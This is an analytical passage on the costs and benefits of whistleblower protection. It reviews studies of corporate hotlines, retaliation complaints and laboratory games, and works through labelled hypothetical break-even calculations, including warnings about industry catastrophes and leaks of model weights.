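Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to JD Supra, the data covered some 15 years and came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline services. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of internal reporting systems, roughly the gap between an average company and one at the 84th percentile, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

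If a company normally paid $10 million in settlements over three years, a 20.4% reduction would save it about $2 million. Companies in the sample average about 130 reports a year each, so handling three years of reports at roughly €500 each would cost about €200,000. If the reports caused the reduction, the channel would save far more than it cost.

However, a well-run company may both encourage complaints and give people fewer reasons to sue. In an article on the website of NAVEX Global (2018), the two researchers say that heavier users of the system were typically more profitable and had been in business longer, so they differed in other ways too. They add that many executive teams had a goal of receiving no reports at all. A company can easily achieve that by not telling its employees about the hotline. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on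 Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that a high number of reports reflects managers' efforts to deal with problems early and does not necessarily mean a company has more of them.

Fewer lawsuits don't always mean less wrongdoing. A manager who learns of harassment through a hotline might stop it, or might persuade the victim to leave quietly. The company avoids a lawsuit either way, but only stopping the harassment helps anyone else.

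These figures measure hotline use, not the effect of legal protection. The European Commission cites a more direct test by Adriana Cordis and Elizabeth Lambert, who compared American states with stronger and weaker whistleblower laws. They concluded that laws protecting private-sector employees reduce corporate fraud by making detection and punishment more likely. States with strong whistleblower laws may also police companies better in other ways, so the laws may not account for all of the reduction.

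### Less misreporting

In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, Wilde (2017) studied what companies did after the government learned of an employee's allegation. The sample came from retaliation complaints to OSHA between 2003 and 2010 and included 317 listed companies, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. These companies misreported less and avoided tax less aggressively than control companies, and the difference lasted for at least two years after the year of the allegation.

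In Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, Wilde's explanation is that a complaint makes managers aware that regulators may look at them more closely. A complaint could have this effect even if the worker loses. OSHA rarely upheld such complaints, so most of the companies in the sample had probably not lost a case.

The main reason to doubt this explanation is that employees may complain when a company's accounting is at its worst. Misreporting might then have fallen anyway, because unusually bad years are often followed by more normal ones. A control group helps only if misreporting at its companies was following a similar trend. The sample also leaves out employees who reported misconduct and faced no retaliation, and those who faced retaliation but never complained to OSHA.

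Wilde's finding is good news for investors and tax authorities. But managers may not count it as a saving, because aggressive accounting can raise a company's share price and a lower tax bill leaves it with more money.

### Unfounded reports in the laboratory

Employers fear that protection will encourage weak employees to invent reports. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) tested this in a laboratory game in which an employer could break the rules, an employee could report it, and a prosecutor decided whether to investigate. Employees with low productivity had a reason to accuse an innocent employer, because protection could save their jobs.

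The experiment compared a "belief-based" rule, under which protection was easy to get, with a stricter "fact-based" rule, which required more than a claimed belief. Easy protection led to more true reports and more fraudulent ones. Because of the fraudulent reports, prosecutors, but not employers, lost trust in reports. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, so employers had less reason to avoid wrongdoing. The fact-based rule reduced these problems.

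The version published three years later, *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), is less encouraging for supporters of a strict rule. It again found that protection led to more reporting, but the predicted improvements in detection and deterrence did not appear. It attributed this only partly to unfounded claims and less informative reports. A stricter test may therefore make reports more accurate without making enforcement effective.

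Both versions come from a game with small stakes. Participants did not risk a career or worry about a patient in a hospital. Real reports also often include emails or test logs that a prosecutor can check. The experiment is useful mainly because the researchers knew who had broken the rules, which nobody knows in a study of real companies.

*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a mathematical model of reporting in Britain's health service, suggests another reason why more reports may not help. Let *B* be what a worker gains if an investigation confirms her report, *P* the penalty she suffers if the authority declines it, and *k* the cost of reporting. She reports only if she thinks the chance of confirmation is greater than

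(*P* + *k*) / (*B* + *P*).

With invented values of 10 for *B*, 8 for *P* and 1 for *k*, she needs a chance above 50%. If protection cuts *P* to 2, the threshold falls to 25%. But if the authority declines every report, the extra reports that protection encourages achieve nothing. A worker who knew this would stay silent if reporting had any downside for her, so the extra reports would have to come from people who overestimate their chances or value speaking out for its own sake. The paper concludes that governments should judge protection by the number of validated investigations, not the number of reports.

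### Two break-even calculations

The costs and savings can go into an extended version of the earlier calculation for the broad view, where *p* was the share of reports that are valid and *H* the harm averted by a valid one. Let *N* be the number of extra reports that protection produces in a year, and *F* the fixed yearly cost of channels and training. The cost *c* now applies to every report, since someone has to investigate the true ones too. Protection pays for itself if

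*NpH* > *Nc* + *F*.

All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Routine fraud at one company | Rare catastrophe across an industry |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reports a year | 40 | 200 |
| Share that are valid | 10% | 5% |
| Average harm averted by a valid report | $150,000 | $200 million |
| Cost per report | $5,000 | $2 million |
| Fixed cost a year | $100,000 | $50 million |
| Total benefit | $600,000 | $2 billion |
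| Total cost | $300,000 | $450 million |
| Break-even share of valid reports | 5% | About 1.1% |

In the fraud example, the result depends mostly on the share of valid reports. The company can learn from past cases what a typical fraud costs and how long an investigation takes, but a change in the law may affect who reports and why. If the valid share falls from 10% to 5%, the benefit barely covers the cost.

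Unfounded reports can also crowd out valid ones. Suppose the company receives 40 more reports, all unfounded, but can still investigate only 40 in total. If it picks those 40 at random, it will miss half of the valid ones. The benefit falls to $300,000, and the whole gain disappears even though the company spends no more.

The $200 million in the catastrophe example is an average per valid warning. It assumes that one valid warning in 500 prevents a $100 billion disaster and the others prevent nothing. If the chance is one in 5,000, the total benefit drops to $200 million and protection costs more than it saves. Protection breaks even at a chance of about one in 2,200. There are no past cases from which to estimate the actual chance.

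The number of false alarms matters much less. If the industry still received ten valid warnings, the number of unfounded ones could rise from 190 to about 965 before the costs exceeded the benefits, provided that it could still investigate them all. People who disagree about protection for warnings of catastrophe may therefore mostly disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, which better data on false reports would not settle.

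Protection can also be worth its cost to society but not to the companies. A company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion in a $100 billion disaster, so it gets at most half the benefit of preventing one. If one valid warning in 1,500 prevents such a disaster, protection brings society about $667 million a year, well above the $450 million cost. The companies would get only about $333 million of that, which is less than the cost, so they would be better off without protection.

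### How channels, secrecy and penalties change the result

The catastrophe example leaves out leaks, whose cost again depends mostly on what employees hand over. Suppose each report has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking. If all 200 reports contain model weights worth $10 billion, the expected total loss is $2 billion, which cancels the entire benefit. If each contains only a test log whose leak would cost $100 million, the expected total loss is $20 million. Limiting what employees may disclose can therefore reduce costs more than a stricter test of which dangers they may report.

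The choice of channel affects both how much a company loses from leaks and how much harm the reports avert. If all 200 employees gave their logs to newspapers, every log would be public and the loss could reach $20 billion, which is a strong reason to send most reports to a confidential recipient first. But if that recipient is an office with no power over lawful dangers, the reports may avert almost no harm and be a waste even when nothing leaks. A good internal channel is cheaper than either and can stop a problem sooner, as long as the managers who receive the report aren't hiding the problem themselves.

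A duty of secrecy helps only if it binds the recipient as well as the employee. The European Union's 2019 directive forbids authorities that receive trade secrets from using or disclosing them more than is necessary to follow up on the report. An American law could add a penalty for officials who leak trade secrets, which would lower the chance of a leak without discouraging employees from reporting.

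Penalties for false reports are riskier because they can deter honest people from reporting. Suppose a penalty prevents 50 deliberately false warnings of catastrophe, saving $100 million in investigations. If it also deters one of the ten employees with a valid warning, society loses $200 million on average. The directive therefore requires penalties only for people who knowingly report false information, so an engineer who misreads her test results in good faith does not face them.
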